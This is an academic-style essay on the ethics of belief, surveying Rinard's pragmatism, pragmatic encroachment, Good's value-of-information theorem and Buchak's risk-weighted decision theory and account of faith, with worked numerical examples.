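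Evidentialists might say instead that you should *try* to believe, since a person can try and fail. Rinard tests this with a story about two mines, each with a captain and hundreds of miners trapped inside. A billionaire will rescue the people in a mine only if its captain believes that the number of stars is even. Captains Merriweather and Bellwether both try to believe it, but only Merriweather succeeds, so his team lives and Bellwether's dies. On the evidentialists' account, Bellwether did everything he should have done, while Merriweather ended up with a belief he should not have had. Rinard thinks this judgment of the two men is backwards.

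In *Problems with purely pragmatic belief*, Avni (2021) argues that Merriweather deserves no more praise than the other captain, by changing the story one detail at a time. In the first version, the billionaire will rescue any team whose captain tells him where the mine is. Both captains tell him, and both deserve the same small amount of credit. In the second, he tosses a coin for each captain who asks, and only Merriweather's lands heads. In the third, a pill with an even chance of producing the belief replaces the coin. In the last, the captains use whatever method they can find, with equal effort and an equal chance of success. This last version is the original story with its missing details filled in, and none of the changes made Merriweather more admirable.

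Avni seems right about the praise, though Rinard could reply that the question was which captain did as he should. But the story doesn't help Rinard there either. On Rinard's account, people should do only what is an option for them, meaning something they can control. If each captain's success was a matter of luck, Bellwether could only try to believe, which he did, and believing was no more an option for him than getting heads on a coin toss.

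Avni also argues that Equal Treatment leads to contradictory advice. Suppose that the billionaire will save the miners if the captain believes that the number of stars is even and believes nothing that Equal Treatment implies he should believe. Avni reasons that the captain should meet both conditions because so many lives are at stake. So he should believe that the number is even. But then this is something Equal Treatment implies he should believe, so to meet the second condition he should not believe it. Evidentialists avoid this contradiction because the evidence never supported the belief. But a similar offer would create the same problem for any theory of action. The billionaire could promise to save the miners if the captain raises his hand and does nothing that the correct theory of action implies he should do. Evidentialists also need a theory of action, to explain why you should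 take the pill, so this objection is as much a problem for them.

Avni's remaining objection is to Rinard's suggestion that, if one race did commit some crime at a higher rate, the harm done by racial profiling would be a powerful reason not to believe it. Avni imagines a police officer who reads a report of such a difference and knows that its authors are always accurate. If she refuses to believe it, she has no reason to ask what explains the difference. If she believes it, she may discover that grocers refuse to serve the group, and that its members break in at night, take food and leave the right money on the till. She could then campaign against the grocers while still refusing to profile anyone.

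Rinard can reply that uncovering an injustice is one of the good consequences of the belief, so a pragmatist would count it too. But the officer can't know about that consequence until she believes the report and investigates. She needs beliefs about what the consequences will be in order to choose beliefs by their consequences, and a pragmatist has to explain how she should form those.

### Beliefs about consequences

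Working out the expected value of holding a belief requires probabilities for its possible results. The philosopher David Christensen argued in 2020 that pragmatists cannot explain where those probabilities come from without epistemic rationality.

What is rational for a person could depend on the facts, whether or not the person knows them. Rinard considers a case in which cutting off your left hand is the best way to achieve your ends, but you don't know this. It seems wrong to say that cutting it off would therefore be rational for you.

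They could come from whatever the person already believes. In *Believing Rationally Given your Actual Beliefs*, Rivas Tinoco (2023) retells two of the cases that Christensen used against this answer. Charlie has eaten many bars of soap, all of which tasted horrible and made him sick, but he is still sure the next will be delicious and good for him. He also thinks this optimism serves him well. The other man is a nineteenth-century slaveholder who finds it useful to believe that enslaved people are better off enslaved. Given what each man already believes, his belief has good expected consequences, so it is rational on this version of pragmatism.

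A pragmatist might say that a belief is rational if the person's evidence supports the claim that holding it would be best. This deals with Charlie's case, but Rinard finds it odd for a pragmatist, because if evidence has no authority over the belief itself, it is unclear why it should have authority over a second belief about the first one's effects.

Finally, they could come from what it would be *rational* for the person to believe about the consequences, with "rational" again understood pragmatically. This is circular, and Rinard accepts that. The account still implies that if you believe something and also believe that you would do better not to, at least one of the two beliefs is irrational.

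The demon example shows how little this circular reasoning rules out. If you believe in the demon, that belief looks wise because it leads you to take the pill and save your family. If you believe that there is no demon, that belief also looks wise, because it spares you a great deal of fear, lets you keep your arithmetic and, as far as you can tell, puts nobody in danger. Each belief supports itself, so the reasoning gives you no grounds to prefer one to the other. Your family's safety depends on your believing in the demon on the basis of good evidence, including evidence you would much rather not have.

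Rinard replied in *Eliminating epistemic rationality* (2022). According to Rivas Tinoco, Rinard accepts that Charlie and the slaveholder believe rationally, and says we are uncomfortable because Charlie's belief harms him and the slaveholder's is wicked. This reply is consistent, and it resembles what one might say about the man who thinks aliens abducted him, whose credences break no rule. But it leaves a pragmatist unable to say what is wrong with Charlie's thinking before he takes the first bite.

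Rivas Tinoco proposes counting a person's experiences and emotions along with their beliefs, so that Charlie's memories of the taste would bear on what he should expect. This gives a better verdict. However, if the taste of the last twenty bars bears on the next one whether or not Charlie benefits from considering it, then it is evidence.

Christensen's is the strongest objection to Equal Treatment, but it doesn't show that evidentialism is true. Someone could still hold that benefits can justify a belief, as long as they base their estimate of the benefits on the evidence, though they would have to give up the idea that pragmatic rationality is the only kind.

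### When stakes change how much evidence is enough

In the cases so far, a benefit was a reason for a belief. According to another view, called *pragmatic encroachment*, the stakes affect how much evidence a person needs to be justified in believing a claim, but they do not count for or against the claim itself.

Quanbeck and Worsnip use an example adapted from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. You are in Boston, waiting for a train to Providence, and a stranger says the train makes all the little stops, including Foxboro. You don't much care, and it seems fine to believe him. In a second version, your career depends on getting to Foxboro as soon as possible, and you overhear the same remark. Many people think you are not justified in believing that the train stops there until you have checked.

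Decision theory explains why you should check. Suppose that acting on a claim gains you 1 if the claim is true and costs you 9 if it is false, and that not acting leaves you at 0. If your credence in the claim is *c*, the expected utility of acting is

*c* × 1 − (1 − *c*) × 9 = 10*c* − 9.

This is above zero only if *c* is above 0.9. Acting has an expected gain of 0.5 at a credence of 0.95 and an expected loss of 0.5 at a credence of 0.85, so you should act only in the first case. In general, the break-even credence is the loss from an error divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from success.

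| Cost of an error, if success gains 1 | Break-even credence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

If the stranger's remark warrants a credence of 0.95, that is enough for the relaxed traveller, who might lose 3 by being wrong, to act without checking, but not for the anxious one, who might lose 99. Anyone who accepts expected utility can agree on this. Encroachers add that the anxious traveller isn't justified in *believing* that the train stops at Foxboro. Their opponents can say that both travellers are justified in believing it, and that the anxious one should check anyway. The arithmetic doesn't settle this disagreement, because it is about how to act.

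Jackson argues in *Belief and Credence* that in this debate, as in several others, it also matters whether the attitude in question is belief or credence. The remark makes it just as likely that the train stops at Foxboro whichever traveller overhears it, so it would be strange for the two to have different credences. Encroachment is more plausible as a claim about all-or-nothing belief.

Encroachers avoid the complaint that nobody can believe something for a reward. The traveller withholds belief because her evidence isn't good enough, and the stakes only determine how good it has to be. But Quanbeck and Worsnip report a difficulty that Worsnip has raised elsewhere. Encroachers usually want a missed appointment to count and a bribe not to, and it is hard to find a principle that includes one and excludes the other. Counting only the bad consequences of *relying* on a belief would exclude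 the demon, who punishes people for the belief itself, but it would also exclude some moral cases that encroachers want to include. In one, a wedding guest takes the only black guest for a waiter because most of the waiters are black. If that belief wrongs the man, more statistics wouldn't change that, so the problem doesn't seem to be a lack of evidence.

Quanbeck and Worsnip prefer to explain the train cases through James's two aims. Liam and Noel support Manchester City, and both accept their statistical model's estimate that the team has a 0.9 chance of beating the bottom club in the league. Liam believes that City will win, while Noel suspends judgment. Suppose that for Liam a false belief is 4 times as bad as a true one is good, and for Noel 19 times. By the same arithmetic as before, Liam believes claims with a probability above 0.8, and Noel only those above 0.95. Quanbeck and Worsnip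 think that neither is making an epistemic mistake.

If so, there is a range of credences at which the evidence permits both believing and suspending judgment. Within that range, they suggest, practical considerations can settle which a person ought to do. The anxious traveller ought to suspend judgment, though believing would not have been epistemically irrational. Stakes can then affect whether a person ought to believe something without changing what the evidence justifies. An evidentialist who thinks that every body of evidence permits only one response will reject this view, because it depends on there being such a range.

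The philosopher of science Richard Rudner had applied a similar argument to research in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He concluded that scientists have to make ethical judgments as scientists, and not only as citizens who care how people use their results.

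Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report how probable the evidence makes it that the drug is safe and leave the decision to a regulator. Rudner had already argued that to report a probability of 0.95, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which raises the same question. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a credence is not the same as accepting a claim about what the credence should be. But in practice scientists can't attach a probability to every instrument reading and background assumption, so Jeffrey's reply is less effective against Rudner's claim about how scientists work than against his logical argument.

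Rudner's argument less clearly supports pragmatic encroachment. A toxicologist might think the drug is almost certainly safe and still refuse to accept its safety as a basis for selling it. If accepting a hypothesis means being prepared to act on it, the argument is about action, and evidentialists can agree with it. It challenges evidentialism only if accepting a hypothesis includes believing it.

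### One "ought" or two

Much of the dispute between pragmatists and evidentialists is about whether "ought to believe" names one standard or two. Rinard means the "should" that settles what to do when a person is deliberating. Suppose someone has released a poison gas in either the city or the country, you cannot find out which, and the country is otherwise nicer. You can still know that, as things stand, you should live in the country. Rinard thinks a person trying to be rational wants that kind of guidance about belief as well. Two conflicting standards cannot provide it, since nobody can both believe and not believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

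Rinard has another argument against a separate epistemic "should" that helps decide what a person ought, all things considered, to believe. Suppose someone will pay you $5 to believe a claim that your evidence is strongly against, and you can do so only by taking a pill. On the view Rinard rejects, epistemic reasons apply only to beliefs, so they don't affect whether you should take the pill, and the $5 makes taking it slightly the better choice. They do apply to the belief, and there they outweigh the $5. The view therefore implies that you should take the pill but should not have the belief you know it will cause. Rinard also asks what evidence and benefits have in common that makes both reasons for belief. Moral and prudential reasons both concern somebody's good, but evidence that a claim is true may do nobody any good.

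A defender of two standards can agree that evidence and benefits have nothing in common, since that is their reason for having two. For them, the $5 case is not a paradox, because whether to take the pill is a practical question and whether the claim is credible is an epistemic one. The two answers conflict only if there must also be a third, overall answer about what to believe.

Rinard allows that there may be a sense of "rational" in which a rational person always follows the evidence, and holds that knowledge, at least in many cases, requires evidential support. But Rinard denies that the standard of always following the evidence has any authority of its own over what a person should believe. On this view, the standard is like the rules of grammar, which people usually have good reason to follow and sometimes have good reason to break. The comparison is not fully convincing, because people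 can work out when to break a rule of grammar without relying on grammar, but they can work out when ignoring the evidence would be beneficial only by following the evidence about what would be beneficial.

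## Buchak's case for two separate standards

On Buchak's view, a person's evidence determines how confident she should be in a claim, and her ends determine what she should do given that confidence. Rinard worried that two standards could conflict about the same belief, but Buchak's practical standard does not apply to credences. In an interview on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, Buchak distinguishes between rationality in what people believe, what they desire, and what they choose, and says that decision theory is about choice.

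Choices depend on credences, but credences don't depend on choices, as the umbrella case shows. What a person should do also depends on what she values, not just on her evidence, so neither standard can replace the other. Buchak thinks that even credences and values together may not determine the choice, because rational people can also differ in their attitudes to risk. Her most surprising conflict between the standards depends on this last claim, and so does most of the criticism.

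Unlike in bribe cases such as the demon and the millionaire, Buchak does not assume that anyone benefits from believing something false, or from holding a belief whether or not it is true. In Buchak's examples, a person who has to act on a claim is always better off knowing whether it is true, because she can then choose the act that will turn out better. But looking for more evidence doesn't always lead to the truth, because evidence is sometimes misleading.

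### Good's theorem

Most people would say that it can't hurt to find out more before making a decision, as long as finding out costs nothing. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967 for people who maximise expected utility. According to Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024), Janina Hosiasson had already proved it in 1931, and Frank Ramsey knew of it but never published it.

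In one of Buchak's examples, a driver has ten critically injured patients. He can take all ten to hospital in his van, which may not start, or take one in his reliable car. Utility here is the number of patients who reach hospital. If his credence that the van will start is 0.9, taking the van has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 1 for the car, so he should take the van.

Suppose a mechanic can first inspect the van, instantly and for free. The driver thinks the van has a one in ten chance of failing the inspection, and that if it fails, his credence that it will start should drop to 0.05. His present credence has to equal the average of his possible later ones, so a pass should raise it to about 0.994. If the van fails the inspection, taking it has an expected utility of only 0.5, so he should take the car.

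| Inspection result and condition of the van | Probability | Take the van now | Inspect, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, and would start | 0.895 | 10 | 10 |
| Passes, and would not start | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails, and would start | 0.005 | 10 | 1 |
| Fails, and would not start | 0.095 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging the last column gives 8.95 + 0.005 + 0.095 = 9.05, so the inspection raises his expected utility by 0.05. Good's proof that free evidence never lowers it goes as follows:

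1. The expected utility of an act now is the average of the expected utilities it would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. For the van, that is 0.9 × 9.944 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 9.
2. Someone who has seen a result chooses whichever act then has the highest expected utility. The act she would have chosen without looking is still available, so she never chooses anything that she then rates below it.
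3. So after every possible result, she expects to do at least as well as if she had stuck with her original choice.
4. An average of numbers that are each at least as high is itself at least as high. So looking has at least the expected utility of acting now.
5. It has more if some result that she thinks possible would lead her to switch to an act that she would then think better.

In symbols, where *e* stands for a possible result,

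Σ *p*(*e*) × max EU(act given *e*) ≥ max Σ *p*(*e*) × EU(act given *e*).

The left side is the value of choosing after each result, and the right side is the value of choosing once in advance. In the driver's case, the whole gain comes from the inspections that the van fails, which happen one time in ten. Switching to the car then raises his expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

The proof assumes that the evidence is free and that the person updates by conditionalization and then maximises expected utility. It also assumes that the possible results are true and divide up the possibilities without overlapping, as "pass" and "fail" do. Pettigrew shows what can go wrong when they overlap. A handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, its owner will tell you so, and if it is ochre, he will tell you that it is teal or ochre. You can then bet on teal, winning 3 if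 right and losing 2 if wrong.

At present, the bet has an expected utility of −1/3, so you should refuse it. But whatever the owner tells you will rule out one losing colour and raise the bet's expected utility to 0.5, so you will accept it. So you should now prefer not to ask, even though asking costs nothing and everything he says will be true. The example assumes that you learn only what his words say. If you knew his rule for answering, you could work out that "teal or ochre" meant ochre.

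### Evidence that costs something

Good's theorem doesn't apply if an inspection delays the journey. Suppose that waiting takes *c* off the value of a successful trip in the van, perhaps because a patient might die in the meantime. The driver pays this cost only if the van passes and then starts, which has a probability of 0.895. The inspection is then worth

0.05 − 0.895*c*.

This is negative if *c* is above about 0.056, so the driver should leave at once if there is more than about a one-in-eighteen chance that the delay will kill one of the ten patients. In Buchak's own version, the patients will certainly die if he delays at all. Stopping to inspect the van then leaves him with only the car, which lowers his expected utility by 8.

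When the evidence is less conclusive, a shorter delay is enough to outweigh the benefit of inspecting. If a failed inspection left his credence at 0.09 instead of 0.05, an inspection without delay would raise his expected utility by only 0.01, and a delay that lowered his utility by about 0.011 would cancel the gain. If a failure left his credence above 0.1, he would take the van whatever the result, so the inspection would be pointless. A high initial credence in the van has a similar effect, because the driver will then usually be delayed without learning anything that changes his mind.

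Buchak also considers a husband who checks whether his wife is faithful. She may be hurt that he checked, which looks like another drawback of gathering evidence. Buchak suspects that she is instead hurt by a fault in his credences or his values. Perhaps he trusts her less than her conduct warrants, or perhaps he doesn't value the marriage enough. If so, the checking adds no harm of its own. Buchak draws this conclusion only tentatively, and a spouse could easily mind having a letter opened even without any complaint about the credences and values behind it.

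### Misleading evidence

Such costs show only that evidence can be too expensive. But even free evidence can make things worse in a particular case, because it can mislead. Buchak uses "misleading" in two senses, one for each standard. Evidence is epistemically misleading when it moves a person's credence away from the truth. It is practically misleading when it makes it rational for her to do something that turns out worse than what she would have done without it.

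When a sound van fails its inspection, the result misleads the driver in both senses. His credence that the van would start drops to 0.05, and he takes the car and rescues one patient when he could have rescued ten. This has a probability of 0.005 and means nine fewer patients are rescued, an expected loss of 0.045 patients. If the van fails and really would not have started, which has a probability of 0.095, he saves the one patient he can take in the car, an expected gain of 0.095. The net expected gain from the inspection is therefore 0.05 patients.

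Evidence can make your beliefs more accurate and still leave you worse off, as an example of Pettigrew's shows. You think that sunny, windy and rainy weather are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to you, and going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is raining. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so you plan to stay in. Then you learn that it isn't raining. Going out now has an expected utility of 10, so you go, and find that it is windy. The evidence was true and raised your credence in the actual weather from a third to a half, but you end up with 6 instead of 8.

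Good's theorem allows that evidence can mislead, but it implies that for someone who maximises expected utility, the risk of being misled by free evidence never outweighs the benefit of being guided correctly. Buchak denies that this holds for every rational person.

### Caring more about how badly things could go

Buchak argues from choices such as one between $50 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. Most people prefer the $50. An expected-utility theorist has to explain this by saying that the second $50 is worth less to them than the first. Buchak accepts that this is true of many people, but thinks that someone could value both equally and still prefer the certain $50 because they care more about what happens if they are unlucky.

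Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a third element to credences and utilities. A *risk function*, *r*, describes how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better. For any probability from 0 to 1, it returns a number from 0 to 1. It takes 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and never falls as the probability rises. List an act's possible utilities from worst to best as *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

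*u*₁ + *r*(chance of at least *u*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(chance of at least *u*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which the person is sure to equal or beat. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the weight she gives to her chance of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², she is risk-avoidant, because she gives chances of improvement less weight than their probability. If each dollar is worth the same to her, the coin toss is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25, so she should take the $50.

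On a theory like this, getting free evidence can be a bad thing. *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (Buchak, 2017) gives the clearest worked example. Mary has worked with Andy for years and has plenty of evidence that he is honest. She needs a partner for her new business, but investigators are looking into whether Andy committed fraud and will soon announce their findings. Partnering with Andy is worth 9 to Mary if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty. Partnering with Bob, a safer choice, is worth 7 either way. She can choose now or wait for the findings without losing anything by the delay.

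| Verdict and truth | Probability | Andy now | Wait, then choose | Bob now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared, and innocent | 0.8 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Cleared, but guilty | 0.08 | −1 | −1 | 7 |
| Found guilty, but innocent | 0.1 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Found guilty, and guilty | 0.02 | −1 | 7 | 7 |

Mary's credence that Andy is innocent is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and her risk function is *r*(*p*) = *p*². Choosing Andy now is worth

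−1 + 0.9² × 10 = 7.1.

Bob is worth 7, so if she has to choose now, she should choose Andy. To evaluate waiting, she has to predict what she will do after each verdict. The investigators will find Andy guilty with probability 0.12. If they do, her credence in his innocence will fall to 0.1 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.83. Andy will then be worth −1 + 0.83² × 10, or about 5.94 using the unrounded credence, so she will choose Bob. If they clear Andy, her credence will rise to about 0.91, and she will choose Andy.

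Waiting therefore gives her a 0.92 chance of at least 7 and a 0.8 chance of 9. It is worth

−1 + 0.92² × (7 − (−1)) + 0.8² × (9 − 7) = −1 + 6.77 + 1.28 = 7.05.

This is less than 7.1, so Mary should choose Andy without waiting for the verdict, even though waiting is free.

Suppose a colleague has the same credences and values as Mary but maximises expected utility. For her, choosing Andy has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8. After a guilty verdict it would still be about 7.33, which is more than for Bob, so she would choose Andy whatever the investigators decided. Waiting for the verdict would therefore neither help nor harm her. A mistaken guilty verdict would mislead her epistemically, by lowering her credence in something true, but not practically, because she would still choose Andy.

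Waiting is worse for Mary because she will be more cautious after a guilty verdict than she now wants to be. After that verdict, choosing Bob would remove a one-in-six risk of a guilty partner and guarantee her 7, and a risk-avoidant person gives a lot of weight to a guarantee. From her present position, waiting offers no guarantee, since the investigators might clear a guilty man. It reduces her chance of a guilty partner only from 0.1 to 0.08, and it reduces her chance of the best outcome from 0.9 to 0.8.

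The result depends on the quality of the investigation, which here is poor. On Mary's probabilities, the investigators would catch only one guilty man in five and would find one innocent man in nine guilty. If they caught four guilty men in five, waiting would be worth about 7.96, and Mary should wait. Buchak explains that the evidence against Andy has to be strong enough to change Mary's choice but not strong enough to settle his guilt. If the chance of a guilty verdict stays at 0.12, that verdict has to leave her credence in his innocence between about 0.81 and 0.89.

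That range depends on the payoffs. In the 2010 example, the risky act was less risky and more rewarding, and the evidence would have lowered the person's credence from 0.89 to 0.05. A risk-avoidant attitude is also not enough to justify acting without more evidence. If the driver with the van had Mary's risk function, taking the van at once would be worth 8.1 to him and having it inspected first about 8.2, so he should still have it inspected.

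### Is a theory wrong if it lets people refuse free information?

Some philosophers would take Mary's choice as proof that Buchak's theory is mistaken. They can't appeal to Good's theorem, because it assumes that rational people maximise expected utility, which Buchak denies. But they can point out how strange it is that Mary prefers not to wait when she knows that she won't regret waiting, whatever the verdict. If the investigators find Andy guilty, she will be glad that she waited, because she will think Bob better than Andy. If they clear him, she will choose Andy, as she would have done anyway, and she won't mind having waited.

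Ahmed presses this objection in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of that title, and adds that avoiding evidence can cost money. Suppose the investigators will send Mary their verdict before she chooses unless she pays 0.04 to stop them. Paying and choosing Andy is worth 7.06 to her (7.1 − 0.04), and receiving the verdict is worth 7.05, so she pays. Her colleague lets the verdict arrive and chooses Andy regardless. Both end up with Andy, but Mary is worse off by 0.04 in all four rows of the table, and both could have known this in advance.

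According to Ahmed, Buchak replies that such a person does worse than somebody else but no worse than she could have done. Mary would like to receive the verdict and then choose Andy whatever it was. She can't count on doing that, because she knows she would prefer Bob after a guilty verdict. So the best plan she would actually carry out is to pay.

Ahmed thinks the better plan *is* available to Mary, since only her own later preference would stop her from carrying it out. He compares her to a man who wants to drink exactly one glass of wine, and would rather have none than two, but knows that after one he will want another. If he is sensible, he will have none, but he still has reason to regret the change in his preferences, because it keeps him from having the evening he most wanted. In one way Mary is worse off than the drinker, because wine changes what he wants, whereas her values of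 9, 7 and −1 stay the same and only her information about Andy changes.

Buchak's fuller reply is that neither the earlier Mary nor the later one is making a mistake. The earlier Mary doesn't expect the investigators' verdict to make her irrational, but she thinks there is too great a risk that it will make it rational for her to do something that is in fact worse. The later Mary judges by different information. Ahmed quotes Buchak as saying that, apart from how things actually turn out, "there is no fact of the matter about which perspective is better".

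That position is consistent but less satisfying as advice, because the earlier Mary knows that the later one will have all of her information and more. People usually defer to someone who knows that much more than they do. Buchak has to say that in a case like this a rational person need not defer even to her later self.

Someone who could stick to a plan would avoid the problem. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can adopt a plan and carry it out even when she would later prefer to do something else. Mary could then resolve to choose Andy and do so even after reading the verdict, so she would have no reason to pay. Ahmed doubts that people can generally do this. Buchak defends the theory without assuming that they can, although Buchak's account of faith does depend on people keeping commitments after evidence turns against them.

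We can also describe the disagreement in terms of *dominance*, the principle that one should prefer an option that is at least as good as another however things turn out, and better in some cases. If we divide the possibilities by verdict, waiting seems to dominate choosing Andy now, because it is just as good if the investigators clear him and better if they don't. Buchak accepts dominance only when it holds for every possibility at the finest level of detail. In the third row of the table, where the investigators condemn an innocent Andy, choosing him now yields 9 and waiting yields 7. So on her version of the principle, neither option dominates the other.

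Ahmed thinks the reasons for accepting the narrow principle also support the broad one. Suppose you prefer one lottery ticket to another, and someone offers you a choice of two bets on a coin toss. Both pay the same fixed prize if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the first pays your favourite ticket and the second pays the other ticket. It seems obvious that you should choose the first bet. Buchak's principle doesn't guarantee this, and a person can meet all of Buchak's requirements and still choose the second.

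### The price of an attractive pattern of choices

Buchak's reason for accepting these drawbacks comes from a set of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) presents the choices with smaller sums. You hold one of a hundred tickets and must choose between L1 and L2, and separately between L3 and L4.

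| Your ticket | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | nothing | $1,000 | nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | nothing | nothing |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 is safe, and L4 to L3, because neither is safe and L4 offers more money. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, however she values money. L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. Only the first eleven tickets can make a difference to either choice, and on those tickets L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4.

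On Buchak's theory, both preferences can be rational. For someone who values each dollar equally and has Mary's risk function, L1 is worth $1,000 and L2 is worth $990.10, while L3 is worth $12.10 and L4 is worth $20.

But such a person won't want to know whether she holds one of the first eleven tickets before she chooses between L1 and L2. If she learns that she does, L2 offers her ten chances in eleven of $2,000, which is worth about $1,653 to her, so she will take it. If she learns that she doesn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Learning before she chooses therefore amounts to taking L2, and she would pay up to $9.90 to avoid learning.

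Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that the same problem affects every theory that allows Allais's pair of preferences, if people can't bind themselves to a plan. The economist Peter Wakker proved a more general result in 1988. The objection to Buchak therefore also applies to anyone who thinks it reasonable to prefer both L1 and L4. Someone who finds that combination irrational can reject Buchak's theory without difficulty. Everyone else has to accept that a rational person will sometimes refuse free information, or explain how she can stick to a plan.

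The claim that free information is always welcome is too weak to settle this. The handkerchief is a counterexample even for people who maximise expected utility, and Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that Good's theorem is not a platitude and may be false. They think people should look before they leap only when looking is a way of making what they do depend on the answer to a question. Mary's certain loss of 0.04 is a more serious objection because it doesn't rely on any general view about information. An expected-utility maximiser who shares her credences and values does better, whatever Andy has done.

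### From what to do to what to believe

The 2010 paper uses these cases against an argument that people have an *epistemic* duty to look for evidence. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Looking at free evidence before acting never lowers a person's expected utility, and it raises her expected utility if the evidence might change what she does.
2. So a rational person doesn't refuse free evidence that might change what she does.
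3. If a rational person doesn't refuse such evidence, then someone who does refuse it is failing in her duty as a believer.
4. So people have an epistemic duty to gather evidence when it is free and relevant.

One of Buchak's two criticisms is that Mary is a counterexample to the second step. By the standard of risk-weighted expected utility, Mary is rational and should decide without the verdict, even though it is free and might change her choice. Anyone who thinks that rational people must maximise expected utility will reject this criticism.

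The other criticism is that the argument moves from the practical standard to the epistemic one. Its first two steps are about getting what one wants, but the third concludes that someone who fails to do that has failed as a believer. An act can be practically required without being an epistemic duty. If the driver takes the car when he ought to take his van, he makes a bad choice, but his beliefs may be exactly what his evidence supports. This criticism doesn't depend on Buchak's theory of risk, since it applies even if Good's theorem holds for every rational person.

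Showing that Mary should not wait also doesn't show that she has no epistemic reason to wait. Campbell-Moore and Salow quote the 2010 paper as saying that what a person must do to maximise instrumental value "is not necessarily constrained by" what she has reason to do to maximise epistemic value. So someone could accept Buchak's account of Mary's choice and still think that, as an inquirer, she ought to find out more. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that a risk-avoidant person may not have even that duty.

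If she does have it, the two standards conflict for Mary. The inaccuracy of her credence can be measured by the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if Andy is innocent and 0 if he is guilty. Her expected score is 0.09 now and would be about 0.0894 after the verdict, so on average she would be slightly more accurate. She therefore has a small epistemic reason to wait for the verdict, but a small practical reason to choose a business partner without waiting. Since nobody is paying her to stay ignorant and she has enough time and attention to hear the verdict, Buchak traces the conflict to the nature of rational action itself.

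## Buchak on committing to a belief

When Mary chooses Andy as her partner without waiting for the verdict, Buchak says she has *faith* in his innocence. Buchak thinks the word names the same attitude in religion, in a husband who trusts that his wife is faithful, and in a driver who counts on his car to start. People who have faith in a claim care whether it is true and are not certain that it is. They also take a risk on it, which means choosing an act that is better than some alternative if the claim is true and worse if it is false. For example, someone who tells a friend a secret takes a risk on the claim that the friend will keep it.

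### Faith as a decision to stop looking

People often say that faith goes beyond the evidence, and in 2012 Buchak rejected several interpretations of what this might mean. One is that faith involves having a higher credence than the evidence supports, but people could hardly do that knowingly, and faith doesn't seem to require self-deception. Another is that faith involves acting as if one's credence were higher. But then someone with faith would have to lie when asked how confident she was. If she acted as if she were certain of God's existence, she would also have to accept a bet that risked a million dollars to win a penny if God exists, which Buchak doubts any religious ethics would recommend.

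Or it might mean being certain of the claim from the start and interpreting all the evidence accordingly. But a person who is certain takes no risk, as far as she can tell. This reading also can't explain why faith in a friend who has kept every secret is wiser than faith in one who has revealed them all.

Buchak thinks that people with faith go beyond the evidence by acting without looking for more of it. A man who hires a private investigator to follow his wife lacks faith in her, however high his credence that she is constant. He also lacks faith if he stumbles on an envelope that contains the answer and opens it to decide what to do. On the 2012 definition, a person has faith in a claim, expressed by a particular act, if and only if:

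1. she performs the act, and it is a risk on the claim; and
2. she prefers committing to the act before she examines more evidence to postponing the decision until she has examined it.

Two people can therefore do the same thing with the same stakes and the same credence, even though only one of them has faith. Suppose Ann and Erin are both 90% confident that Dan keeps secrets. Ann acts on faith when she simply tells him her secret, but Erin doesn't, because she tells him hers only after asking a third person about him. People with faith can still collect evidence for other purposes. A Christian who studies the evidence for the resurrection to persuade others can have faith, as long as his own churchgoing doesn't depend on what he finds.

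The definition puts no condition on a person's credence except that she is not certain. She can therefore have faith while believing exactly what her evidence supports. Whether the act is also practically rational depends on the conditions that made it rational for Mary to choose Andy. She must start with a high credence, any evidence against the claim must be inconclusive, and she must either lose something by waiting or be averse to risk.

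In 2017 Buchak added a third requirement, that the person would go through with the act even after receiving evidence against the claim. This matters most for long projects such as a marriage, a degree or life in a religious order, where contrary evidence will probably turn up whether or not anyone looks for it. Faith can then be stronger because a person is willing to take bigger risks or because she would hold out against stronger evidence.

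### When the evidence turns against a commitment

Suppose that Mary has chosen Andy and can't avoid hearing that he was found guilty. Her credence in his innocence falls from 0.9 to about 0.83, as conditionalization requires. Her faith governs her action, so she stays with Andy, although she would now prefer Bob if she went by her credences alone. Faith doesn't require her to resist the change in credence, and Buchak is not sure that she could.

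This is the conflict between the earlier and the later Mary again. Buchak accepts that the later Mary is better placed to have accurate credences, but not that she is better placed to choose, since acting on her new preference benefits her only if the verdict is correct.

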